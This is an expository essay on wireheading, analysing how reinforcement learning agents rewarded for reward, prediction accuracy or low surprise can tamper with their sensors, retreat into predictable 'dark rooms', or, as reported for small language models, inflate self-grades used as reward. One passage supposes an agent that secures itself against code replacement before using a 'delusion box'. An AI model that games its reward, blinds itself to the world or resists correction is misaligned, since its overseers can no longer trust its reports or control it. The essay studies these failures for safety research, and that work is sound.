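# Epistemic utility and the wireheading problem for reinforcement learning agents

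## Wireheading and the agent that can rewrite its own observations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action and shifting its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. The designer chooses the reward to represent a task, but training depends only on the reward. An agent that can tamper with whatever produces the reward can therefore set it to the maximum without doing the task, which researchers call wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will modify its sensors so that they always report the top reward.

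Instead of reward, an agent could maximise epistemic utility, a measure of how good its beliefs or predictions are. Reward can be faked, but the computer scientist Laurent Orseau argued that knowledge can't, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. His reason was that an agent can't plant new knowledge in its environment, because it already knows what it is planting. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that can't be faked. If so, accuracy can be faked, even though it sounds like nearly the same thing as knowledge.

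An engaged agent keeps choosing actions whose observations depend on the outside world, not only on its control of its own inputs. A robot that has taped a photograph over its camera isn't engaged, however well it predicts what the camera will show.

### Rats with a lever

The idea of wireheading goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that animals will work for an electric current to the brain. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of how the work began. An electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. The experimenters gave a mild shock through the electrode whenever the rat walked into one corner of a large box, and it kept going back there.

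They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform, with mash in both arms and current delivered halfway down the right one. The rat learned to stop at the halfway point and never went on to the food. When the experimenters let a rat switch on the current with a lever, it did so about once every five seconds. After they cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The word "wirehead" came later, from the novelist Larry Niven, who wrote in 1969 about people addicted to current from a brain implant.

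An agent can score well while failing its task without wireheading. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, mention a program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle one spot and collect a stray reward there without finishing the race. Its designers had chosen a bad score, but the score worked as they had built it. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement. Majha and colleagues treat the two as separate kinds of failure, while Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, count wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward. The labels matter less than the difference in remedy. A better choice of score would fix the boat program but wouldn't stop an agent that can overwrite any score it gets.

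### Histories, environments and a prior

The central argument about wireheading and knowledge comes from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, because no real computer can run it exactly. AIXI is useful for showing what an agent would do if it reasoned perfectly about the reward it had.

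At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. The list of actions and observations so far is the history, *h*. The environment is a computer program that turns actions into observations. The agent doesn't know which program, so it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every program that might be the true one. AIXI's prior gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of 2^−*n*, so shorter programs get more weight.

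Each observation then changes those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Since the programs in Ring and Orseau's set-up are deterministic, the agent rules out every program that would have produced a different observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose there are three candidate programs, A with probability 1/2 and B and C with 1/4 each. When the agent presses a button, A and B would output a light and C would output nothing, so before the press the agent expects the light with probability 3/4. If the light comes on, the agent rules out C, and the probabilities of A and B become 2/3 and 1/3.

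Two more ingredients turn these beliefs into behaviour. A utility function *u*(*h*) gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and a horizon function *w* fixes how much the utility at each future step counts. The agent then picks the action with the highest value, which Ring and Orseau define by looking ahead one step at a time:

value of action *a* after *h* = sum over observations *o* of P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × value of the history *h*, *a*, *o*

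value of a history = *w* × *u*(history) + value of the best next action

Each observation of the ordinary reward-maximising agent consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and everything else the agent perceives. The agent's utility is just the latest reward, and its horizon gives equal weight to each of the next *m* steps and none to later steps.

The weakness here is that utility is a function of the history of what reached the agent, so the state of the world affects it only through the observations it causes. Everitt and Hutter contrast this with a utility agent, which evaluates the state of the environment as it represents that state internally. Their utility agent for chess tries to reach a winning position on the board, because a falsified report of a win doesn't change the board. The drawback is that somebody has to write down a function over states, and nobody knows how to do that for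 a goal like making people happy. The function also has to take the agent's internal representation of the world as input, and in a neural network the designers may not be able to interpret that representation.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model interference with an agent's inputs using a hypothetical device, the delusion box, which sits between the agent and an inner environment. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program for the box to run. The ordinary action goes to the inner environment, which produces an observation. The box applies the agent's program to that observation, and the agent receives only the output. The initial program changes nothing, so at first the agent sees the original observation. The inner environment has no access to the box.

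The agent isn't told that part of its action controls its own inputs. It has to learn this as it would learn any other fact about its surroundings, and it assigns some probability *P* to the existence of a delusion box.

When does the reward-maximising agent use the box? If the box exists, the agent can program it to output a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, Ring and Orseau count the attempt as earning nothing. On those terms using the box is worth at least *P*. Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone, and write *r* for the average reward it then expects in a world that has one. For a world with no box they assume the best possible honest result, a reward of 1 throughout. Leaving the box alone is then worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, or 1 − *P*(1 − *r*). The box is the better choice once

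*P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5 the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3, so an agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work will take control of its reward by the time it is two-thirds sure that it can. With *r* = 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.91. Only an agent that already expects the maximum reward has nothing to gain from taking control.

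"By the time" is the right phrase, because both assumptions are stacked against the box. The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and it may well switch sooner. Suppose that trying the box cost nothing in a world without one, so that the agent expected *r* there either way. Using the box would then be worth *P* + (1 − *P*)*r*, against *r* for leaving it alone, and any probability above zero would be enough. (Ring and Orseau don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the same arithmetic.)

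The argument also needs the agent to become confident that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for *P* to be as high as necessary. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) accepts that exploration can push *P* arbitrarily close to 1, but notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal notation. Ring and Orseau are open about this and mostly offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems.

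A reward-maximising agent only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information from the world. It could still see the chessboard, but its reward would no longer depend on the game. An agent that maximises correct predictions would have to replace the observations themselves, which would blind it to the world.

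Africa and Ting reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. They assume a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on observations, a manipulating action that is always available and always yields 1, and task actions that yield at most some *r*_task below 1. They discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. Manipulating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing the task once, and then whatever is best, is worth at most *r*_task + γ/(1 − γ). The gap is at least 1 − *r*_task, which is positive, so the best policy always manipulates. The algebra is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can get the maximum reward by manipulating in every state, with no penalty for doing so.

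### Agents that had the chance

Simulations agree with the theory when the experimenters build in a way to wirehead. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo of AIXI-like agents, has a grid world with a tile that replaces the agent's reward with the largest number feasible in JavaScript, about 10^16. Majha and colleagues added tiles that corrupt observations, for instance by making the agent appear to be surrounded by gold wherever it goes. Agents that planned far enough ahead used the tiles consistently, while agents with less computing power sometimes failed to. These experiments illustrate the theory well but are weak evidence for it, because the experimenters put an enormous reward a few squares away from the agent.

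Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and in one condition used each model's grade of its own answer as its reward. When Llama wrote summaries in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. In another condition, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward. Self-grades on summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so a good part of the inflation was overconfidence unrelated to the reward.

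In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On top of the task reward, they earned a bonus of at most 0.75 per episode for relieving artificial "needs", such as seeing new views. When Metoyer gave them an action that reset the needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on all 200 sampled layouts, finishing the task earned more than an agent could get without finishing it. The best strategies Metoyer found pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task. The trained agents didn't learn to do this, and their choice of actions stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run solved the task.

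Calculations about ideal agents don't reliably predict how trained agents behave. A weak planner can overlook a way to rewrite its observations that the ideal agent would use, and a standard learning algorithm can fail because of one that the ideal agent would hardly use.

### Randomness and ignorance

Ring and Orseau's argument covers only deterministic environments, where the history and the next action fix the next observation. The agent can still be unsure what it will see, but only because it lacks information. For example, before the agent opens a sealed box with a coin inside, it gives heads a probability of 0.5. Once it has looked, it knows which face is up, and every later look will show the same face.

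In a stochastic environment, the next observation is partly random even to an agent that knows the environment completely. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step, it again gives heads a probability of 0.5, but this prediction never improves because there is nothing left to find out. Bayes' rule also covers this case. It multiplies each candidate environment's probability by the probability that the candidate assigned to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Crossing out programs is the special case in which the candidates assign only probabilities of 1 or 0.

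Many situations mix randomness with ignorance. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability. The agent expects heads with probability 3/4. If the first toss comes up tails, the agent knows the coin is fair, but the next toss is harder to predict because the probability of heads is now 1/2. An agent rewarded for knowledge would gain from the first toss, while one rewarded for accurate prediction would be worse off. Orseau says in the MIRI interview that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments, because it may mistake noise for information.

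### Scoring a forecast

To reward an agent for accuracy, a designer needs a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. If the agent gives an event probability *p*, the Brier score is the squared error, which is (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. In base 2, the same forecast scores −0.51 if it rains and −1.74 if it stays dry. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of zero scores minus infinity.

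Both rules are proper. A score is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability it believes, provided that the report doesn't affect the event. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest at *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 0.7 expects 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from hedging at 0.5, and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Absolute error is not proper. With the same belief, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42 and claiming certainty gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

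A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports about a fixed event, but it does not constrain which events the agent arranges to forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a fair coin and about 0.01 on something it is 99% sure of. An agent that can choose its own observations can therefore greatly improve its score without misreporting its beliefs.

Surprise is −log₂ *p*, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to what it observed. Each face of a fair coin has probability 1/2, so seeing it carries 1 bit of surprise. Entropy is the average surprise the agent should expect, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the fair coin, that is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and tails 3.32, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. An observation that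 is certain in advance has zero entropy.

### Four candidates for the reward

A designer who wants to reward epistemic success can base the reward on at least four quantities. The most direct is the agent's success at predicting its next observation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates Ring and Orseau's worry that the output of a delusion box is easier to predict than the world. The designer could instead score the agent's beliefs about hidden states, which are features of the environment that the agent has to infer, such as whether a door out of view is locked. The designer would then need something to compare those beliefs with.

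The remaining candidates, surprise and information gain, reward the agent for observing something it did not already know. Surprise gives a larger reward the less probable the observation was, while information gain rewards a reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The two are easy to confuse in a deterministic environment, where lifting the lid on the sealed coin gives 1 bit of each. Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair also gives 1 bit of surprise, but no information about which environment the agent is in.

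## Rewarding an agent for predicting its next observation

The most direct way to reward accuracy is to make the agent guess each observation before it arrives, and give it a utility of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ring and Orseau call this a prediction-seeking agent. It has the same horizon as the reward-maximising agent, so it tries to make as many correct predictions as it can over the next *m* steps.

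The agent guesses the observation it considers most probable, given the history and the action it has just chosen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* includes that action explicitly in the formula. This matters because when the action includes a program for the delusion box, the agent knows the program before it guesses.

### The argument for using the box

Ring and Orseau's Statement 3, which again rests on an argument and not a proof, is that this agent will use the delusion box.

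A predictor that initially gives the true environment a probability of *w* makes roughly log₂(1/*w*) errors before it learns that environment. That is about three errors if *w* is 1/8 and about ten if *w* is 1/1,024.

The set of all environments that contain a delusion box includes the true environment, so the set starts with a higher probability than the true environment alone. Ring and Orseau infer that the agent needs fewer errors to become convinced that there is a box than to work out exactly which environment it is in.

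This step isn't rigorous. Environments with a box also differ in the observations they predict, so an error can rule out some of them as well as some without a box. It follows only that an agent more than half sure of the exact environment must be more than half sure that there is a box. The agent must also have tried the box, because until then it would observe the same things in an otherwise identical environment without one. Ring and Orseau assume enough exploration, as they did for reward, but for this agent every experiment risks a wrong prediction.

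Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining probability, Ring and Orseau expect the agent to immediately program the box to output a predictable sequence. This sequence replaces the observations from the inner environment, which might have caused prediction errors.

A threshold of one half is higher than necessary if trying the box has no downside. Suppose the agent expects to see a light with probability 0.95 and gives probability 0.1 to having a delusion box. It can program the box to show the light. If the box exists, its prediction is certain to be right. If the box doesn't exist and the program has no other effect, its prediction is right with probability 0.95. The overall probability of being right is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, slightly higher than the 0.95 it would have without trying the box. (Ring and Orseau don't make this argument, but it follows from their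 definitions.) An agent with a working box could keep doing this indefinitely and always see what it predicted.

### What a perfect forecaster still loses

The box is one case of a more general problem with rewarding accuracy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties and define two quantities that add up to a forecaster's expected penalty:

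expected penalty = penalty of a perfect forecaster + extra penalty for wrong beliefs

They call the first quantity the entropy and the second the divergence. For the logarithmic score, this entropy is the expected surprise defined earlier, so a perfect forecaster's expected score is minus the entropy. In the earlier formula for the Brier score, *q*(1 − *q*) is the entropy and (*p* − *q*)² is the divergence, where *q* is now the true probability.

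An agent that watches a fair coin but believes that heads has probability 0.7 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.29, of which 0.25 is entropy and 0.04 is divergence. Learning that the coin is fair removes the 0.04. Nothing the agent could learn about the coin would remove the 0.25, but it can avoid that penalty by watching something fully predictable instead.

An agent that can choose its observations can lower the entropy as well as the divergence, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of improvement. This is how the fair coin compares with a constant signal, for an agent that knows both perfectly:

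| Score | Fair coin, per step | Constant signal, per step | Gain from the constant signal over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 500 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 | 250 |
| Logarithmic score in base 2 (higher is better) | −1 | 0 | 1,000 |

A designer can't avoid this by choosing a different proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the entropy of every proper scoring rule is concave, so a random mixture of two signals has a penalty at least as large as the average of their separate penalties. A fair coin is an equal mixture of "always heads" and "always tails", which means at least one of these constant signals must be at least as good as the coin. The same reasoning applies to any random observation with finitely many outcomes.

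The designer could add a bonus for certain outcomes, since a proper score stays proper when the added amount depends only on the outcome. But the agent would still prefer a predictable signal, and the bonus would only change which one. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.3 from the Brier penalty whenever heads comes up. The coin's expected penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but the penalty for a signal that always shows heads falls from 0 to −0.3.

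A predictable signal can change over time. The box could show the digits of π or replay a film that the agent has memorised, because the score depends only on whether the agent knows what is coming.

### Errors that stop and errors that don't

Whether the agent's uncertainty comes from ignorance or randomness makes no difference for a single guess, but it matters over many steps because errors from ignorance end as the agent learns.

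Suppose that each observation is 0 or 1, that the environment is deterministic, and that the agent initially gives the true environment a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. Hutter proves in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the agent makes at most 20 errors, however long it runs. When the agent guesses wrong, it gave the actual observation a probability of 1/2 or less. The candidate environments that predicted this observation therefore hold at most half of the remaining weight, and the agent rules out all the others. The total weight starts at 1 and at least halves with every error, but it can't fall below 2^−20 because the true environment is never ruled out, so the agent can make at most 20 errors.

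Hutter also shows that some sets of candidates reach this limit. One example is a set of 2^20 equally likely environments, one for each possible pattern of the first 20 observations, with every observation after that being 0. The agent has no information to guide its first 20 guesses, so it gets ten right on average, but in one of these environments it gets all 20 wrong.

Other scores give similar limits. The agent's total surprise is at most 20 bits, because the surprises add up to −log₂ of the probability it initially gave the whole sequence, and that probability was at least 2^−20. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the probabilities the agent gives to wrong observations add up to at most ln(2^20), or about 13.9.

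These results are for a predictor that watches a sequence without acting. The halving argument still holds for the prediction-seeking agent, whatever actions it takes, because the environment receives the agent's action but not its guess. The argument fails if the guess is itself the action. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* shows only that each error in that case eliminates at least one program, which would allow on the order of 2^20 errors here instead of 20. The paper describes better bounds as likely but does not prove one.

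In the deterministic example, the box can therefore prevent at most 20 errors. If the agent has already learned to predict the inner environment perfectly, the box prevents none, and both options earn the same utility. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks ties by a fixed ordering of its actions, so whether it keeps looking at the world would depend on which action comes first.

Ring and Orseau also define an ideal version of each agent, which knows the true environment when it plans. They make an exception for the prediction-seeking agent, whose ideal version still guesses from the ordinary prior. Without this exception, the ideal version would never guess wrong in a deterministic environment and would have no use for the box.

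An exact tie is unlikely, because an agent that learns by Bayes' rule seldom becomes completely certain. If it is 99.9% sure of what it will observe from the world and 99.99% sure of what it will observe from the box, it still slightly prefers the box. And an agent that turns on the box early never learns the inner environment, so it always risks errors if it turns the box off. In deterministic environments, Statement 3 is therefore right about which option the agent prefers, but the incentive may be very small.

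The bound on prediction errors can be large. AIXI's prior assigns a weight of about 2^−1,000,000 to an environment that takes a million bits to describe, so the bound allows a million errors. An agent with a horizon of a thousand steps could then make errors throughout that horizon, and it would matter little in practice that the errors must eventually stop.

In a stochastic environment, an agent may never stop making errors. If each observation is the toss of a fair coin, every guess has a 1/2 chance of being wrong, no matter how much the agent has learned. The agent would avoid these errors if the box gave it a constant signal, so the advantage of the box grows without limit, by an average of half a correct prediction per step.

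Learning helps more if the coin is biased, but not by much. Suppose it lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent initially gives the correct description of the coin a probability of 2^−20. An agent that knew the bias from the start would always guess heads and be wrong about 100,000 times in a million tosses. By Hutter's bound for stochastic environments, an agent that has to learn the bias makes fewer than 2,400 more errors on average. Knowing the bias from the start would therefore prevent at most 2,400 errors, while the box would also prevent the other 100,000.

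Ring and Orseau consider only deterministic programs, so they don't make this comparison. But their conclusion is best supported in stochastic environments, which their argument doesn't cover.

### Short horizons and costs

In Ring and Orseau's set-up, even an agent that looks only one step ahead would program the box, because the box works as soon as it is programmed. The agent expects one correct prediction from the box and half a correct prediction from a fair coin.

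A short horizon can keep the agent from going to the box if the box is some distance away. Suppose the agent is watching a signal that it predicts correctly 80% of the time, and the route to the box takes ten steps, during which it can only guess at 50%. On the way, it makes three fewer correct predictions than it would have made by staying. At the box it gains 0.2 correct predictions per step, so it needs another 15 steps to make up the loss, and it will set out only if its horizon is longer than 25 steps. This fits the simulations by Majha and colleagues, in which agents needed to plan far enough ahead to use the corrupting tiles consistently. But an agent that reaches the box by chance will still use it.

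A penalty for turning on the box has very different effects in the two kinds of environment. Suppose the penalty is applied once and equals the reward for 25 correct predictions. In the deterministic example, turning on the box is never worthwhile, because it prevents at most 20 errors. With the fair coin, the agent makes up the penalty after 50 steps and gains from then on.

If using the box carries a penalty at every step, the agent compares that penalty with its error rate without the box. It will keep using the box instead of predicting a fair coin for any penalty below 0.5 per step, and instead of predicting the biased coin for any penalty below 0.1. In the deterministic example, the box saves 20 errors in total, so even a penalty of 0.01 per step outweighs the benefit after 2,000 steps. A small penalty might therefore be enough to keep an agent engaged with a simple deterministic world,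 if the designer can tell when the agent is using the box. Metoyer's penalty of 0.1 per press worked in a simulation that registered every press.

Even if the designer does nothing to discourage it, blocking out real observations is risky for the agent because it can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau extend their model to let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They consider a special case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and lets the real observations through. In a complex environment, this would lead to many errors for a long time, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. To do that, it needs information about its surroundings, but it also makes errors while gathering that information. Ring and Orseau call this the agent's "cruel dilemma" and suspect that it may find the box appealing anyway.

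The danger might at least delay the agent's retreat. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a fixed goal could first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent could do the same. It would engage with its environment for a while, but only so that it could safely ignore the environment later.

### Forecasters that can't act

The argument fails for a predictor that has no influence over what it observes. Hutter gives the example of someone who uses a weather forecast to choose between an umbrella and sunglasses. Leaving aside the butterfly effect, this choice doesn't change the weather. The entropy of tomorrow's weather is the same whatever the forecaster does, so the forecaster can improve its expected score only by improving its beliefs. Proper scoring rules come from this kind of setting. Waghmare and Ziegel note that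 meteorologists first used them to evaluate forecasts.

An agent that acts can contain a predictor of this kind. A designer could use accuracy only to train the agent's beliefs and use a different reward to choose its actions. The accuracy score would then give the agent no reason to seek out the box, although the other reward might. The prediction-seeking agent, by contrast, uses the same score to train its beliefs and to choose where it goes and what it looks at.

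A forecaster that can't act may still have influence, because people may act on its predictions. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to steer the people it advises towards more predictable actions.

### A trap without a box

An agent can also make its observations predictable without tampering with its sensors. In the MIRI interview, Orseau warns against understanding knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did, because its predictions there would be optimal. A dark, silent room that locked behind the agent would be one such trap. Orseau adds that his own knowledge-seeking agent would assign no value to such a trap.

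Predicting all possible futures is harder than the task Ring and Orseau set their prediction-seeking agent. An agent that knows only one corridor of a deterministic maze can walk up and down it and predict every observation it receives. But it can't predict all possible futures, because it doesn't know what it would see if it turned left at the end. The trap removes this difficulty by making every action lead to the same observation, so the agent knows all the futures still open to it.

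The prediction-seeking agent has no reason to leave the corridor. It already predicts correctly at every step there, so exploring the rest of the maze can only reduce the number of predictions it gets right. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that it can do both by turning in circles. A robot rewarded for accurate predictions could end up doing the same. Its observations would still come from the world, so it would count as engaged, but it would have no reason to find out anything new. Making its sensors tamper-proof would rule out the delusion box but would not change this behaviour.

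## The dark room objection and agents trained to avoid surprise

An agent that found a dark, silent room and stayed there would make almost no prediction errors. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about this room for years, because some of them think human brains work by keeping prediction error low. This view, called predictive processing, explains perception, learning and action by that single aim. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends the idea to all living things. Free energy, in his sense, is an upper bound on surprise, and organisms act to keep it low.

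Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that most people would find a few hours in a dark room boring and a few weeks unbearable. That is a problem for the theory that the brain aims to avoid surprise. A designer who rewards an agent for avoiding surprise has a different problem, because the agent would have that aim and might well stay in the room.

### Surprise compared with what?

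Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present the dispute as a conversation. Thornton asks where the probabilities used to calculate a creature's surprise come from. If they are just the frequencies of raw sensory data, the best policy is "blocking out sensory data altogether", and the next best is to move to the least stimulating place. Ring and Orseau expect the first policy from an agent with a delusion box, and the second is Orseau's trap.

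The probabilities could instead come from the creature's interpretation of the world. Thornton imagines going to a football match, finding the players running around the edge of the pitch, and deciding it must be an athletics meeting. But if a theorist can attribute any interpretation at all to the creature, the theory becomes true by definition.

Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model, and that both evolution and learning shape this model. A dark room provides very regular sensations, but a creature that expects a varied life will find them surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models suited to caves.

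Suppose a creature's model always gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. In surroundings that match the model, its surprise averages 0.47 bits per step. In the dark room its surprise is 3.32 bits at every step, so it should leave. But in a room where the light never goes out, its surprise would be only 0.15 bits per step, which is lower than in its normal surroundings. Fixed expectations therefore give the creature a reason to leave the dark room and also a reason to move into a permanently lit one. If it had a delusion box, it could program the box to show light.

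### A model that learns

The result changes if the agent learns its probabilities. Suppose it starts as if it had already seen light nine times and darkness once, and updates the counts with every observation. Its surprise at the first step in the dark room is still 3.32 bits. After ten dark steps, it gives darkness a probability of 11/20, and its surprise at the next dark step is 0.86 bits. After 90 dark steps, its surprise at the next one is 0.14 bits.

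After 86 steps, the agent's total surprise in the room is about 40.1 bits, compared with at least 40.3 bits on average over the same time in its normal surroundings. The room's advantage keeps growing from then on, so an agent with a horizon of a thousand steps should go in and get used to it. This calculation is not part of the published debate, but Friston accepts its main premise, that a creature can reduce surprise by changing its model as well as its surroundings.

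His reply therefore works for creatures with expectations that experience can't easily overturn. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) mentions an innate aversion to dehydration and learning from experience as sources of such expectations. An artificial agent that learns everything from its own observations has only learned expectations. Its designer could fix some expectations in advance, but that would amount to giving the agent a goal, and this goal, rather than the avoidance of surprise, would keep it out of the room.

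### Does the theory fit any behaviour?

A person in a dark room would eventually leave to eat, but Sun and Firestone argue that hunger would not make an agent leave if it only minimises prediction error. Hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, so the agent can expect to get hungrier and hungrier and has no reason to do anything about it.

Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's reply would get the agent out of the room, but worry that the same kind of explanation would fit any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, then they dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations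 are either false or trivially true.

It is also unclear why a prediction should lead to action. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier. If the prediction could not be revised, only drinking would remove the error, but people on a religious fast or a hunger strike do seem to revise such predictions.

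Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer the dark room objection by arguing that brains make optimistic predictions and hold some of them with great confidence. An animal's body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, so the animal looks for food. A hunger striker temporarily holds social or ideological expectations with more confidence than bodily ones. They add that the theory is testable, because once a researcher has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, all its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

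In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. They doubt that anyone would stay even then. If the optimistic predictions also cover friends and hikes, they argue, the theory has reintroduced desires under another name. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, complains that the theory has no desires, drives or reward signals. Sun and Firestone also ask about pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep an eye on them, but if predictions fulfilled themselves, the expectation would make them drink more.

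The charge of triviality matters less for an artificial agent, because its designer can write down the initial expectations and observe how the agent behaves. Van de Cruys and colleagues are right that behaviour would then follow from those expectations. But the improved room illustrates a risk for the designer, because an agent that expects a certain glucose reading is satisfied by anything that produces it, including a faulty sensor.

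### Would curiosity get the agent out?

*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, answers the original objection differently. They argue that leaving the room increases prediction error at first, but what the agent learns outside helps it predict better later. They formalise this with expected free energy, which includes a reward for information gain. They concede that this account may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. Sun and Firestone ask how far ahead the agent is supposed to look, and note that people reread poems they already know well.

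An artificial agent trained to avoid surprise benefits from learning about the world outside the dark room only if it will later have to make predictions about that world. If it can stay in the room for its whole horizon, this learning won't reduce its errors. A direct reward for information gain, which is different from a reward for low surprise, could still lead it to leave.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) start with a "desire distribution", which specifies how often the agent should make each observation. One kind of agent tries to make the most probable observations under this distribution, which is the same as minimising surprise under a fixed model. Another kind tries to make its observations match the whole distribution.

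If the desired mix is 90% light and 10% darkness, an agent that minimises surprise would choose constant light, while one that matches the mix would choose darkness a tenth of the time. Millidge and colleagues show that only the matching objective contains a term for information gain. The surprise-minimising objective instead favours a narrow range of futures. In both cases someone still has to supply the desire distribution, because the agent's inference does not produce it.

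### Training an agent to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that learn their expectations entirely from their own experience. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The reward is the log probability of the agent's current state, according to a distribution fitted to the states it has already visited in that episode. Training works as follows:

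1. At the start of each episode, the program clears the history of states and records the first one.
2. The agent chooses an action. Besides the current state, it receives the parameters of the fitted distribution and the number of steps so far.
3. The environment produces a new state, and the agent's reward is the log probability of that state under the distribution fitted to the earlier ones.
4. The program adds the new state to the history and refits the distribution.
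5. After collecting enough experience, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's behaviour.

The extra inputs in step 2 matter because the same state earns a different reward depending on the history. They also let the agent plan for these changes, so it can accept an unfamiliar state now if that state leads somewhere it can become familiar with.

In Tetris, the fitted distribution is the fraction of past steps on which each cell held a block. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty adds −0.11 to the reward and finding it full adds −2.30 (using natural logarithms). If the agent keeps clearing rows, the upper cells stay empty, so the board stays familiar.

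This reward differs from the prediction-seeking agent's because SMiRL's distribution ignores the order of states. A light that switches on and off at every step is perfectly predictable, but SMiRL would give each state a probability of 1/2, however long it observed the light. A prediction-seeking agent would get a high reward for watching a film it had memorised, while a SMiRL agent would get one only if the picture stayed much the same.

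### Tetris, fireballs and a treadmill

Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments, where things change even if the agent does nothing useful. Besides Tetris, they used two scenarios from the video game Doom in which enemies throw fireballs, and a simulated two-legged robot that had to avoid falling. They compared SMiRL with two methods that reward novelty, ICM and RND, and with an agent trained on the actual task reward. They ran each method six times on the games and twelve times on the robot tasks.

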